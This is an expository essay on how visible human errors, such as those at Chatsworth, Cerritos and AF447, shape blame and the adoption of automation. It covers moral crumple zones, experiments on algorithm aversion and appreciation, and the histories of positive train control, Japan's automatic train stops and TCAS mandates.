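People who work with a machine may be blamed for its failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

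In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, watching systems more than steering. French investigators cited training, the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's responses, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other aircraft.

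The pattern recurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's factory-installed automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. Before federal investigators published these details, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

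Such cases can create a loop in which a machine fails, the public blames the person working with it, and the event then looks like a reason for more automation. After the Three Mile Island accident, a local journalist argued that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. The president's commission also stressed human failures, but one of its central recommendations was better design for human operators, to help them see what the reactor was doing.

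Elish's counterexample to the moral crumple zone is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised event. A minister who chooses a remedy in the first weeks is therefore acting when the explanation that blames the operator is likely to be strongest.

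### Products that are ready before the failure

A finished product also has its greatest advantage in those weeks. According to the textbook chapter *Establishing Causality*, people use causal stories in policy debates to persuade policymakers to adopt a specific solution. A vendor can supply both the story and the solution. Ozer and colleagues note that private firms develop most of the algorithms that American public agencies use, because the agencies lack the money to build their own. At least four states have used one company's COMPAS software to assess defendants' risk, and more than twenty police agencies have used another company's program to choose where to patrol.

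Advocates of automation need not be vendors, and some have a general case for it that predates any particular scandal. Bell (2021) writes in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that AI could in theory reduce inconsistent decisions caused by low-level officials' discretion, though he also worries about its opacity.

Readiness matters because political interest may fade before a new program can be installed. Suppose a minister stays interested in mistaken releases for six months. A program that another prison service already uses might need three months for the contract, security checks and installation. One that exists only as a proposal might take a year to build and nine months to test, by which time the minister has moved on. A legislature can get around this by ordering an unfinished program and setting a deadline, so that the failure still prompts a commitment, although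 the program gets its authority only when the engineering is finished.

The fastest remedies, however, are suspending the clerk, which a manager can do the same afternoon, and requiring a second signature, which takes only a memo. Installing a ready machine is still quicker than hiring and training new clerks or redesigning the office. Salespeople also earn commissions on machines, but not on second signatures.

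### When the response is more staff or training

The main objection to the third premise is that unions, professional bodies, budgets and liability law often discourage organisations from using machines. *Just Culture*, from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), takes the view that accidents happen because entire systems fail, not because people do. A profession that wins this argument can ask for more colleagues, better equipment or shorter shifts. Employers may also need its cooperation to run any new machine.

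Machines also have running costs, including wages. Suppose a prison service makes 1,000 releases a week, one of them mistaken, and its program wrongly stops 2% of the correct ones. The program would hold up about 20 people who should be free for every mistaken release it could catch. Staff would have to review each stopped release quickly, and some of the people wrongly held might sue.

Liability can limit a machine's formal authority without preventing its use. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Vendors have a similar reason to sell programs that only recommend, since the person who signs off remains responsible. Fear of liability can then make that person defer to the program, which gives it more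 authority in practice. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to contradict an AI assessment that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable if he was wrong.

Some conditions make a machine the likelier response:

- Several people have made the same mistake, so dismissing one of them will not reassure anybody.
- The task has a right answer that software can check against a record, such as a release date.
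- A product is already in use elsewhere, and somebody with access to the minister is promoting it.
- Officials have to announce a remedy before an inquiry reports.

Discipline alone is more likely after a single incident with an obvious culprit. More staff or training is more likely where the work depends on judgement, false alarms are expensive, or an organised profession can block changes to its members' jobs. These are inferences from how blame and lead times work, and a count of real cases could show any of them to be wrong. The effect of staff shortages is the hardest to predict. They strengthen the case for hiring, but if nobody applies, a union that would otherwise resist a machine may accept one that shortens its members' shifts.

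## Whether people prefer machines after seeing people fail

Officials who replace clerks with a program need voters to tolerate it and staff to use it. A clerk's public mistake should make both more likely. There is less experimental evidence for this than one might expect, because psychologists have paid more attention to how people react when the machine is wrong.

### Errors by people and errors by algorithms

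In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasts of outcomes such as grades and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas beat human judges. Sixty years later many people still preferred human judges, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tried to find out why.

In the first of the five experiments, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some of them made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Others watched a statistical model make the forecasts, saw both sets of errors, or skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus of up to $10.

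People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, even though the human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on this task and 90–97% more on another about airline passengers. Among participants who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better, but the group still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), the published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing the comparison and rejecting the model in the first experiment, and of 0.12 to 0.23 in three later ones.

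A public that has just read about a careless clerk is more like the participants who saw only human errors. Seeing those errors did not make them significantly less likely to choose the human forecaster. In the last experiment, with 354 people, the human forecaster was a stranger rather than the participant. Seeing the stranger's errors lowered average confidence in the stranger's forecasts from 3.11 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, whereas people who saw their own errors did not lose significant confidence in themselves. Despite their lower confidence in the stranger, too few participants staked their money on the model instead for the researchers to detect a shift.

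This result is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks. Participants who skipped the practice already chose the model more often than the human, which left less room for human errors to increase that preference. The errors were also routine misses that harmed no one, the kind that newspapers don't report.

### Advice from a machine that has not yet failed

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move toward advice when they don't know the adviser's record. Their measure was

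weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest that it came from other participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 30% when it was labelled as other people's. For someone who first guessed 183 pounds, that would mean a second guess of 174 in the first case and 177 in the second.

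The difference is a Cohen's *d* of 0.42. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.42 means a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The preference also appeared when 215 people forecast the popularity of songs and when 286 people predicted romantic attraction (*d* = 0.44). When participants could pick their adviser, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant. The 119 academic researchers who forecast the result of the attraction experiment wrongly expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Professionals who made forecasts regularly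 relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

None of this contradicts the finding about errors, since Logg and colleagues did not show participants an algorithm that had failed. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found no general preference for human advice, but in the same forecasting experiment, people who received bad advice cut their use of an automated adviser significantly more than their use of a human one. A common explanation is that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so a mistake surprises them more. If so, people think most highly of a machine before they have worked with it, which is when a minister reacting to a scandal would be buying it.

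### When a machine takes over from a human adviser

*Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018) came closer to studying a handover. Participants made 20 forecasts and got a new adviser after the tenth. At first, they used an automated adviser more if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced another machine. After it gave bad advice, participants whose automated adviser had replaced a human used it less than the other group did and rated its advice as worse.

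*Out with the humans, in with the machines* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2021) reports a later experiment in which participants made either humanitarian or business forecasts. When a machine replaced their human adviser, participants reported more negative emotions and faulted the adviser more for its mistakes.

The early boost fits the claim that human failures help machines, though the harsher judgments afterward suggest that it may not last. But the boost may reflect the contrast between two advisers more than disappointment with people, because the swap came at a fixed point in the experiment regardless of how well the human adviser had done.

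### How far people generalise one failure

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested how readily people generalise from one official's or one algorithm's failure to others, in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In the original story, an algorithm had made the decision, but half of the participants read a version in which a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky.

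The table gives average ratings from five of the studies, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to err) to 7 (likely to err).

| Task that went wrong | Participants | Another algorithm, after an algorithm failed | Another person, after a person failed | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments | 300, nationally representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
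| Detecting benefit fraud | 202 with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Preventing child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to how people group others. Participants saw algorithms as outsiders that are all much alike, and people as varied. The difference disappeared when the researchers told participants that the algorithms had been trained by different contractors and had little in common. This result is hard to explain if people simply dislike algorithms or hold them to a higher standard.

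This asymmetry mostly weakens the claim that visible human failures speed the transfer of authority to AI. A scandal over one clerk harms the reputation of other clerks less than a scandal over one program harms that of other programs, so a clerk's failure gives people less reason to want a program in every prison. If the two kinds of scandal were equally common and equally visible, public opinion would probably become less favorable to machines.

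However, the participants never compared a person with a machine. Those who read about a failed person rated another person, not the algorithm that might take over the job. A participant could think the next clerk would probably be fine and still think a program would be better. The studies in the table also had no group that read about no failure, so the ratings show which kind of failure people generalise more, but not how much either kind changed their minds.

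The explanation based on groups also suggests that one clerk's failure might lower trust in other clerks if people think they all share the same weakness. An advocate of the program would have to persuade people that they do, for instance that anyone's attention lapses after the two-hundredth file.

### Error, bias and corruption

Human unfairness may increase people's preference for machines more than human error does. Longoni and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bigman and others that people view automated systems more favourably when thinking about inequality or unfair treatment. The same research group found that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. People seem to assume that an algorithm doesn't act out of prejudice, even if its results are just as skewed.

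*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) extends this reasoning to corruption, treating Albania's AI minister as evidence that the public sees powerful people as carrying a "baggage" of relationships and interests that an AI lacks. The paper bases this on one government's announcement and does not measure public opinion. It also concedes that algorithms can be biased, and that people accept a human judge's authority partly because they can seek redress when the judge is wrong.

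Seeing an official take a bribe may still make people favor a machine more than seeing one make a mistake would. Software can mix up records, much as a clerk can confuse two surnames, but it has no motive to take money. Corruption may also make officials look like a group of outsiders who are all the same, which is how participants saw algorithms. In a separate check with 300 people, Longoni and colleagues found that participants saw ordinary human employees, including government ones, as members of their own group. People might not see officials in a corrupt ministry that way, in which case they would generalize from one official's failure to the rest. This argument extrapolates from Longoni and colleagues' theory, and a survey experiment could easily refute it.

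### Distrust of officials

There is weak evidence that people who trust government less also support government AI less, rather than wanting machines to replace the officials they distrust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes one study in which general information about ethical AI did little to change trust or policy support. People's existing attitudes, including their trust in government and in AI, were stronger predictors.

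One reason may be that the government buys the machine. A voter who thinks ministers are corrupt has grounds to prefer a program to a clerk, but also has grounds to suspect the contract, the contractor and whoever chooses the settings. A good survey would therefore ask separately about the officials whose decisions the machine would take over and the officials who would commission it. Someone who trusts the ministers but not the clerks would be likely to support the machine. General questions about trust in government don't distinguish between these two groups of officials.

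Attitudes also differ between countries. The review describes a 2020 survey of 142 countries that found large regional differences in trust in AI for decision-making. Prahl recounts an older study in which Indian car mechanics rated an automated system's advice as less trustworthy than a human's, while American mechanics did the opposite. Most of the experiments described here used American participants, so their results may not apply to Albania.

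### Advice, decisions about oneself, and laws

The same person can use a satnav every day, refuse to let a program decide their own parole, and vote for a law that imposes the program on prisoners, so experiments on one of these attitudes are weak evidence about the others.

The evidence on advice, level 2 of the authority scale, is the most favourable to machines. The participants who gave more weight to an algorithm's guess still decided the final answer themselves.

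Citizens usually cannot choose who handles their own case, but they can decide whether to apply. Longoni and colleagues asked 201 people who had or were expecting children whether they would apply for family assistance if they needed it. Reluctance averaged 3.97 out of 7 among those who had read about an algorithm's failure and expected an algorithm to handle their claim, compared with 2.93 among those who had read about a person's failure and expected a person to handle it (*d* = 0.55).

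Support for a law depends more on what people think a machine should be allowed to do, including to others. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked 242 Americans and Canadians to rate whether it was appropriate for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road, and whether the law or some other authority should forbid it. On a five-point scale of permissibility, the human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. The difference (*d* = 1.60) is about four times as large as most of the effects on advice. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person judging the human driver would give a higher rating than a random person judging the program about 87% of the time.

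People also objected to machines making decisions about parole, medicine and military strikes, even when those decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute part of this objection to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. People might object less to a prison program that checks surnames against court records than to one that decides on parole, because comparing records doesn't seem to require feelings.

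In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested attitudes to more recent uses of AI through a British survey experiment on tax, welfare and bail. Some respondents read about services run by people, and others about services that used AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the description stressed that officials could not understand the system's decisions, that the state could not easily do without it, or that citizens could not challenge it. The experiment did not vary whether officials had failed beforehand, so it cannot show whether a scandal would have softened these reactions. It does suggest that the order of the arguments matters. Supporters of a new system can point to speed when it is announced, while the problems with appeals and dependence become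 apparent later.

People resist machines less when a person stays involved. Bigman and Gray found less aversion to a machine that only advised. A 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, found that AI seemed more legitimate when it supported human decisions than when it replaced them. In a study of 304 people by Longoni and colleagues, one algorithm's failure no longer counted more heavily against the next algorithm if a person would make the final decision. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

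A government that wants public support after a scandal therefore has good reason to introduce its machine at level 2 and emphasise the human who signs. Doing so reassures people about the machine's formal authority, but none of these experiments followed participants long enough to see whether they stopped checking its work.

### From a laboratory choice to a political one

Laboratory results are most useful for predicting who will resist. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, though this compares separate experiments. Voters judging a program that replaces prison clerks are comparing it with strangers, while the clerks are comparing it with themselves. The public can therefore support a machine even when the people who have to work with it are hostile to it.

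The size of a political effect is much harder to predict. Participants in these experiments usually decided within minutes, for stakes of a few dollars, and nobody campaigned for or against the algorithm, as unions, vendors and opposition parties do after a real scandal. Many of the algorithms were also simple, such as a statistical model of student performance or an average of earlier guesses. People may react differently to a system that can explain its answers in conversation.

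The political effect of a small shift in attitudes also depends on how much support there was to begin with. Suppose a scandal moves attitudes toward a prison program by a *d* of 0.2, which is smaller than most of the effects above. If attitudes follow a bell curve and 45% of voters supported the program beforehand, support rises to about 53%, enough to win a referendum. If only 20% supported it, support rises to about 26% and the program remains unpopular. But ministers seldom put decisions about software to a referendum. They act on what they think voters will tolerate and on their own wish to avoid blame, so a scandal might lead them to adopt a machine even if public opinion doesn't change.

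A direct test would randomly assign people to read about no failure, an honest mistake or a bribe, then ask them to choose between better-trained clerks and a program with a stated cost and error rate. Researchers would ask separately about advice, the participants' own case and a binding law, and repeat the questions six months later. They would need about 130 people in each group they compared to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.35. They should also run the test with prison staff, because clerks can ignore a program that only makes recommendations, even if voters like it.

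## Safety machines required after human error on railways and in the air

Unlike a clerk advised by a program, a train crew cannot ignore a machine that applies the brakes. Governments have required many such machines, often after a driver, pilot or controller made a fatal mistake. The machines follow fixed rules and are much simpler than modern AI, but they make good test cases because statutes and accident reports record when each one was first proposed, required and used.

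### How positive train control stops a train

Positive train control (PTC) is the American name for systems that brake a train when its crew fails to. The U.S. Code (2008) defines PTC by the four things it must prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. Railroads may choose their own equipment. Most versions go through roughly the same steps, which IEEE's *Positive Train Control* and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describe:

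1. A computer on the locomotive stores a map of the line's slopes, curves and speed limits, and keeps track of where the train is.
2. Equipment beside the track reports the state of signals and switches to a central server, which tells the train by radio how far it may go.
3. The onboard computer continually calculates the distance the train would need to stop.
4. If the train is about to break a limit, the computer warns the engineer, as Americans call a train driver.
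5. If the engineer does not respond in time, the computer applies the brakes at normal strength, and then at emergency strength if necessary.
6. The engineer cannot cancel the braking. The train has to stop completely before anyone can release the brakes.

The third step depends on the train as well as the track. If the brakes act at once, a train moving at speed *v* stops within a distance of

*d* = *v*² ÷ 2(*b* − *gs*),

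where *b* is the deceleration that the brakes provide, *s* is the downhill slope, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose a commuter train and a freight train are both travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and their brakes provide 0.5 and 0.2 metres per second squared. On level track the commuter train needs 400 metres to stop and the freight train needs 1,000. On a 1% downhill slope the commuter train needs about 500 metres, but the freight train needs nearly 2,000. A 20-second warning adds another 400 metres to each. A system that used one fixed distance would brake commuter trains much too early or freight trains too late.

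PTC is at level 4 of the authority scale because it overrides a person who is driving, but its scope is narrow. It does not drive the train or replace the signals and dispatchers, and it was not designed to protect people who walk or drive onto the tracks. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* counts 7,695 American rail deaths in the ten years to February 2016. Of these deaths, 95% involved trespassers or level crossings, and only 75 of the dead were train passengers.

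### Chatsworth and the law of 2008

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people, including the commuter train's engineer, and sent 102 injured passengers to hospital. The next day, Metrolink's spokeswoman said the company believed its engineer had failed to stop at the signal. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, later agreed. Its report, *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*, concluded that he missed the signal because he was texting, and that the lack of positive train control (PTC) contributed to the accident.

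Both chambers of Congress had passed versions of the Rail Safety Improvement Act before the crash. The House of Representatives approved its version by 377 votes to 38 in October 2007, and the Senate passed a different one unanimously on 1 August 2008. Negotiations over a final text were under way when the trains collided, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015), a report to Congress from the US railway safety regulator. The House passed a combined version on 24 September and the Senate accepted it on 1 October, according to the record attached to U.S. Congress' *Public Law 110-432* (2008). President George W. Bush signed the act on 16 October, 34 days after the crash.

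The three texts differed considerably on PTC:

| | House version, October 2007 | Senate version, August 2008 | Law, October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to install it | The largest freight railroads | Railroads that had scheduled PTC in their own safety plans | The largest freight railroads and all regular passenger railroads, on specified main lines |
| Deadline | End of 2014 | End of 2018 | End of 2015 |
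| Could officials change the deadline? | Yes, by up to two years later | Yes, but only to an earlier date | No |

The House terms come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*, published while the bill awaited its final vote, and the Senate terms from the U.S. Senate's *Railroad Safety Enhancement Act of 2008* (2008). Under the Senate version, a railroad could have escaped the deadline by leaving PTC out of its plan. The final law removed that option and made the Senate's deadline three years earlier. But eleven months before the crash, the House had already voted for a firm obligation and an even earlier date, so an ordinary compromise might have produced a similar law. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Chatsworth "expedited the legislative process", a weaker claim than that it produced the law.

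### Old proposals and their costs

The idea of stopping trains automatically was far older than the bill. In 1922 federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install devices that did this on part of their track. The railroads then asked to install a cab display that only warned the crew instead, and the regulators agreed in 1930. On the authority scale, this reduced the machine's role from overriding the engineer to informing him.

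In 1969 an engineer missed a red signal near Darien, Connecticut, and the collision killed four people. In response, the NTSB made its first recommendation on automatic train control. In 1990 it put the technology on its first list of "most wanted" safety improvements. In 2005 workers left a switch in the wrong position at Graniteville, South Carolina, and a train ran into another parked on a side track. Chlorine escaped from a damaged car and killed nine people. This accident helped prompt the 2007 bill.

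Cost had been the main obstacle. An advisory committee set up by the regulator estimated that PTC would cost the largest railroads between $1.2 billion and $7.8 billion over 20 years and prevent at most about $850 million in accident costs. In 2005 the regulator issued standards for railroads that wanted PTC, but concluded that the safety benefits to railroads could not justify making it compulsory. In 2008 the Bush administration called a fixed deadline "arbitrary" and said the technology was still unproven. The railroads' association also objected to a fixed date.

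The Chatsworth crash did little to change these calculations. In 2009 the regulator estimated that PTC would cost more than $10 billion to install. Maintenance would cost another $850 million a year, more than nine times the estimated safety benefits of $90 million a year. Supporters hoped PTC would also make railways more efficient, but the Congressional Research Service expected little such benefit from the versions that most railroads were installing. Both chambers had already passed a bill before the crash, despite opponents' strong economic argument. After the crash, opponents would have had to make that argument to the families of the 25 people killed. The railroads' association instead issued a statement supporting the bill on the day the House voted.

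Organised professions sometimes resist new machines, but the rail unions did not resist PTC. The signal workers' union supported the House version of the bill, while the engineers' union supported the Senate version and backed PTC as a supplement to existing methods. Rail labour still feared that companies would use PTC to reduce crews to one person. When the system was finished, the regulator's head, Ronald Batory, said that it did "not take the place of the men and women" who run trains (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). Limiting a powerful machine to a narrow role in this way seems to make it easier to accept.

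### Two collisions in Maryland

Crew errors also caused two collisions in Maryland, which killed 27 people between them. Neither led to a national requirement for automatic braking.

On 4 January 1987, three Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase and into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, which hit them at high speed, killing sixteen people. Conrail's engineer and brakeman had been smoking marijuana, and tape covered the whistle that should have alerted them to the signals. Passenger trains on the line already had equipment that slowed them automatically if the engineer did not respond, but the freight locomotives had only signal displays and the whistle. In November 1987 the federal regulator ordered automatic control for freight trains on this line, the Northeast Corridor between Washington and Boston. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, signed in June 1988, wrote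 the requirement into law. The act also led to federal licensing of engineers and penalties for disabling safety devices.

On 16 February 1996, a commuter train left a station near Silver Spring, and its engineer apparently forgot that the last signal required him to prepare to stop. The train hit Amtrak's Capitol Limited, killing eight passengers and three crew members. Investigators blamed the crew and also the officials and companies that had changed the line's signals without studying how the changes might contribute to human error. Within days the regulator issued an emergency order that changed crew procedures but gave no new authority to machines. Trains without automatic protection had to proceed slowly after a station stop until the engineer could see the next signal, and crew members had to call out restrictive signals to each other.

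In 1997 the NTSB recommended automatic train separation on all track that passenger trains used. The regulator replied in 1998 that the equipment was expensive and that freight companies, which owned much of the track, would have to invest too. It worried that the cost would lead to cuts in passenger services and push travellers toward more dangerous forms of transport.

The difference between the two responses fits the idea that a machine's readiness matters. At Chase the machine was already in use on the same tracks, and regulators only had to extend it to more locomotives. Around Silver Spring, trains had no comparable system, and passenger and freight companies would have had to agree on one. The death tolls, 16 and 11, were similar and so probably mattered less. But the drugs and the tape made Chase a scandal as well as an accident, so readiness was not the only difference.

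### Why Congress extended the deadline after Philadelphia

The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2010) gave railroads 18 months to submit their plans and until 31 December 2015 to put the systems into operation. On 12 May 2015, seven months before the deadline, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after entering a 50 mph curve at 106 mph, killing eight passengers. The engineer had been distracted by radio conversations about a nearby train that had been hit by a projectile, and he probably thought he had already passed the curve. According to the NTSB, positive train control would have prevented the derailment.

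Lawmakers had already been moving to extend the deadline, and the effort stalled after the crash, Metro Magazine reported. Another visible human failure had at first helped keep the deadline in place, but many railroads still lacked the required equipment. Of 29 railroads interviewed for GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, 20 expected to finish between one and five years late, and three had no estimated date. Union Pacific, the largest freight railroad, had not equipped any of its 6,532 locomotives, according to PBS NewsHour.

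Several problems caused the delay. A PTC system has more than twenty major components, and before the law no one had designed or tested them to work together. The railroads also had to make their systems compatible, because locomotives often run on other companies' tracks. One large freight railroad had to decide which of 260 such companies needed the equipment. Radio frequencies were hard to buy, and there were few suppliers. By August 2015, the regulator had received only three of 38 required safety plans.

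The railroads' conduct is harder to judge. The law gave them seven years' notice, and they used some of that time to narrow its requirements. Their association sued the regulator over the tests for exempting a line, and the settlement and later rule changes reduced the track covered from about 70,000 miles to about 60,000. But publicly funded commuter railroads also fell behind, so reluctance among freight companies cannot fully explain the delay.

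A railroad that missed the deadline would have faced fines from 1 January 2016. Freight and passenger companies warned Congress that they would probably have to stop traffic on major routes. Congress therefore had to choose between extending the deadline and risking a shutdown of much of the railway, which would have caused political damage within weeks. It attached the extension to a highway funding measure, U.S. Congress' *Surface Transportation Extension Act of 2015* (2015), which the president signed on 29 October 2015. The act moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that had installed the equipment and obtained their radio frequencies.

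Regulators transferred authority to machines much faster where the equipment already existed. Amtrak had an older speed-control system on the line but had not set it to slow northbound trains before the Philadelphia curve. The regulator made Amtrak do so before trains ran there again, less than a week after the derailment. In a similar accident in December 2013, a commuter train entered a 30 mph curve in the Bronx at 82 mph, and four people died. The train's control system prevented collisions but did not enforce the curve's speed limit. The regulator ordered the railroad to add speed control and, until it did, to have a second crew member check the engineer at certain locations.

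In June 2018 PTC covered 66% of the required freight network but only 2% of the passenger network. Trains crashed in Washington State in December 2017 and in South Carolina in February 2018, on lines where PTC was still being installed. In South Carolina the signals had been switched off that night so that workers could install PTC equipment. PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles by 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline and more than twelve years after the law passed.

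### Japan's automatic train stops

Japan required a simpler machine and installed it much sooner. On 3 May 1962 a freight train passed a stop signal near Mikawashima station in Tokyo and derailed across the adjacent track. A passenger train ran into it and blocked the line in the other direction. Passengers climbed down onto the tracks, and a few minutes later a second passenger train hit them and the wreckage. The accident killed 160 people.

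After a fatal collision at Rokken in 1956, Japanese National Railways, the state company that ran most of the network, planned to install alarms in its drivers' cabs. After the Mikawashima accident, it added automatic braking to the alarms, extended the plan to all its lines and brought it forward. It finished in April 1966, less than four years after the accident. The company owned both the track and the trains, so it did not need to negotiate with hundreds of others. It also had less track to equip, roughly 20,000 kilometres against about 93,000 for PTC, and the American railroads equipped more kilometres per year.

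The Japanese machine also had less authority. As a train approached a red signal, an alarm sounded in the cab. If the driver did not press a button within five seconds, the emergency brakes came on. If he did, he kept control of the train, even if he then drove through the signal. This puts the machine at level 3, where a machine acts unless a person stops it. The design protects against a driver who is asleep or ill, but not against one who presses the button from habit. In December 1988, a driver at Higashi-Nakano in Tokyo ran into a stationary train although the alarm system was working. He and a passenger died. The railway then sped up its adoption of a version that calculates a safe speed and brakes by itself, much as PTC does.

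Even a machine that can brake a train can only enforce the limits people give it. A speeding commuter train derailed at Amagasaki in 2005 and killed 107 people. According to the Congressional Research Service, a later audit found that on many curves, Japanese railways had set automatic braking to trigger at speeds too high to prevent a derailment.

### How an airliner avoids a collision

The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) gives instructions to pilots without using air traffic controllers or ground radar. It sends radio signals that trigger replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft. The time a reply takes gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the reply itself normally contains the other aircraft's altitude. From successive replies, TCAS estimates the time left before the two are closest:

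time left = distance ÷ closing speed.

Two airliners flying toward each other at 450 knots each close a nautical mile every four seconds. If they are 12 nautical miles apart, they have 48 seconds before they meet. At cruising altitude, this is about when TCAS issues a "traffic advisory", an alert to look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, when they are less than nine nautical miles apart, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units first exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

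TCAS never recommends turns, because its measurement of direction is too imprecise. It also gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal, so it issued none before the 2025 collision over Washington. On its own, TCAS is at level 2, because it recommends a manoeuvre that the pilot must fly.

### Cerritos and the American mandate

Engineers began work on collision avoidance after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The collision over San Diego in 1978, one of the accidents that Kingdon's interviewees mentioned, added pressure for such a system. In 1981 the FAA chose TCAS as the system to develop. Airlines were still testing it when a small Piper aircraft and an Aeroméxico airliner collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, on 31 August 1986. The collision killed all 67 people on the two aircraft and 15 on the ground.

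The Piper's pilot had entered restricted airspace without permission, and the controller did not notice his aircraft. The NTSB gave the limitations of the air traffic control system as the probable cause and listed the pilot's mistake as a contributing factor. It also criticised the principle that pilots should "see and avoid" each other, since they have difficulty spotting small, fast-approaching aircraft from the cockpit. Because the official explanation for the human failure at Cerritos included the limits of human eyesight, it makes using a machine look reasonable without much need to blame anyone for carelessness.

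Congress required TCAS in the Airport and Airway Safety and Capacity Expansion Act, which became law on 30 December 1987, 486 days after the collision. The FAA's rule of January 1989 gave airlines until the end of 1991 to install it on aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats. Later in 1989, Congress allowed the FAA to extend the deadline to the end of 1993 so that airlines could install the equipment in stages. This two-year extension was shorter than the five-year extension Congress allowed for PTC. The FAA had already spent years developing TCAS, and airlines could install it without rebuilding anything on the ground.

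Even if TCAS had been on board, it could only have warned the Aeroméxico crew that another aircraft was near. It could not have given an instruction to climb or descend, because it needs the other aircraft's altitude to choose a manoeuvre and the Piper's transponder did not report it. The FAA addressed this with a separate rule requiring altitude-reporting transponders around the busiest airports. Without that rule, crews with the mandated TCAS would still have received no instructions for avoiding aircraft equipped like the Piper.

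### Überlingen and the rule that pilots follow the machine

Congress had required airlines to carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, but there was no agreed worldwide rule for what a pilot should do if it contradicted a controller. On 31 January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two Japan Airlines aircraft and told the wrong one to descend. Its captain kept descending although TCAS instructed him to climb, and the other aircraft also descended, following its own TCAS instruction. The aircraft missed each other only because the first captain dived at the last moment, and about a hundred people were injured.

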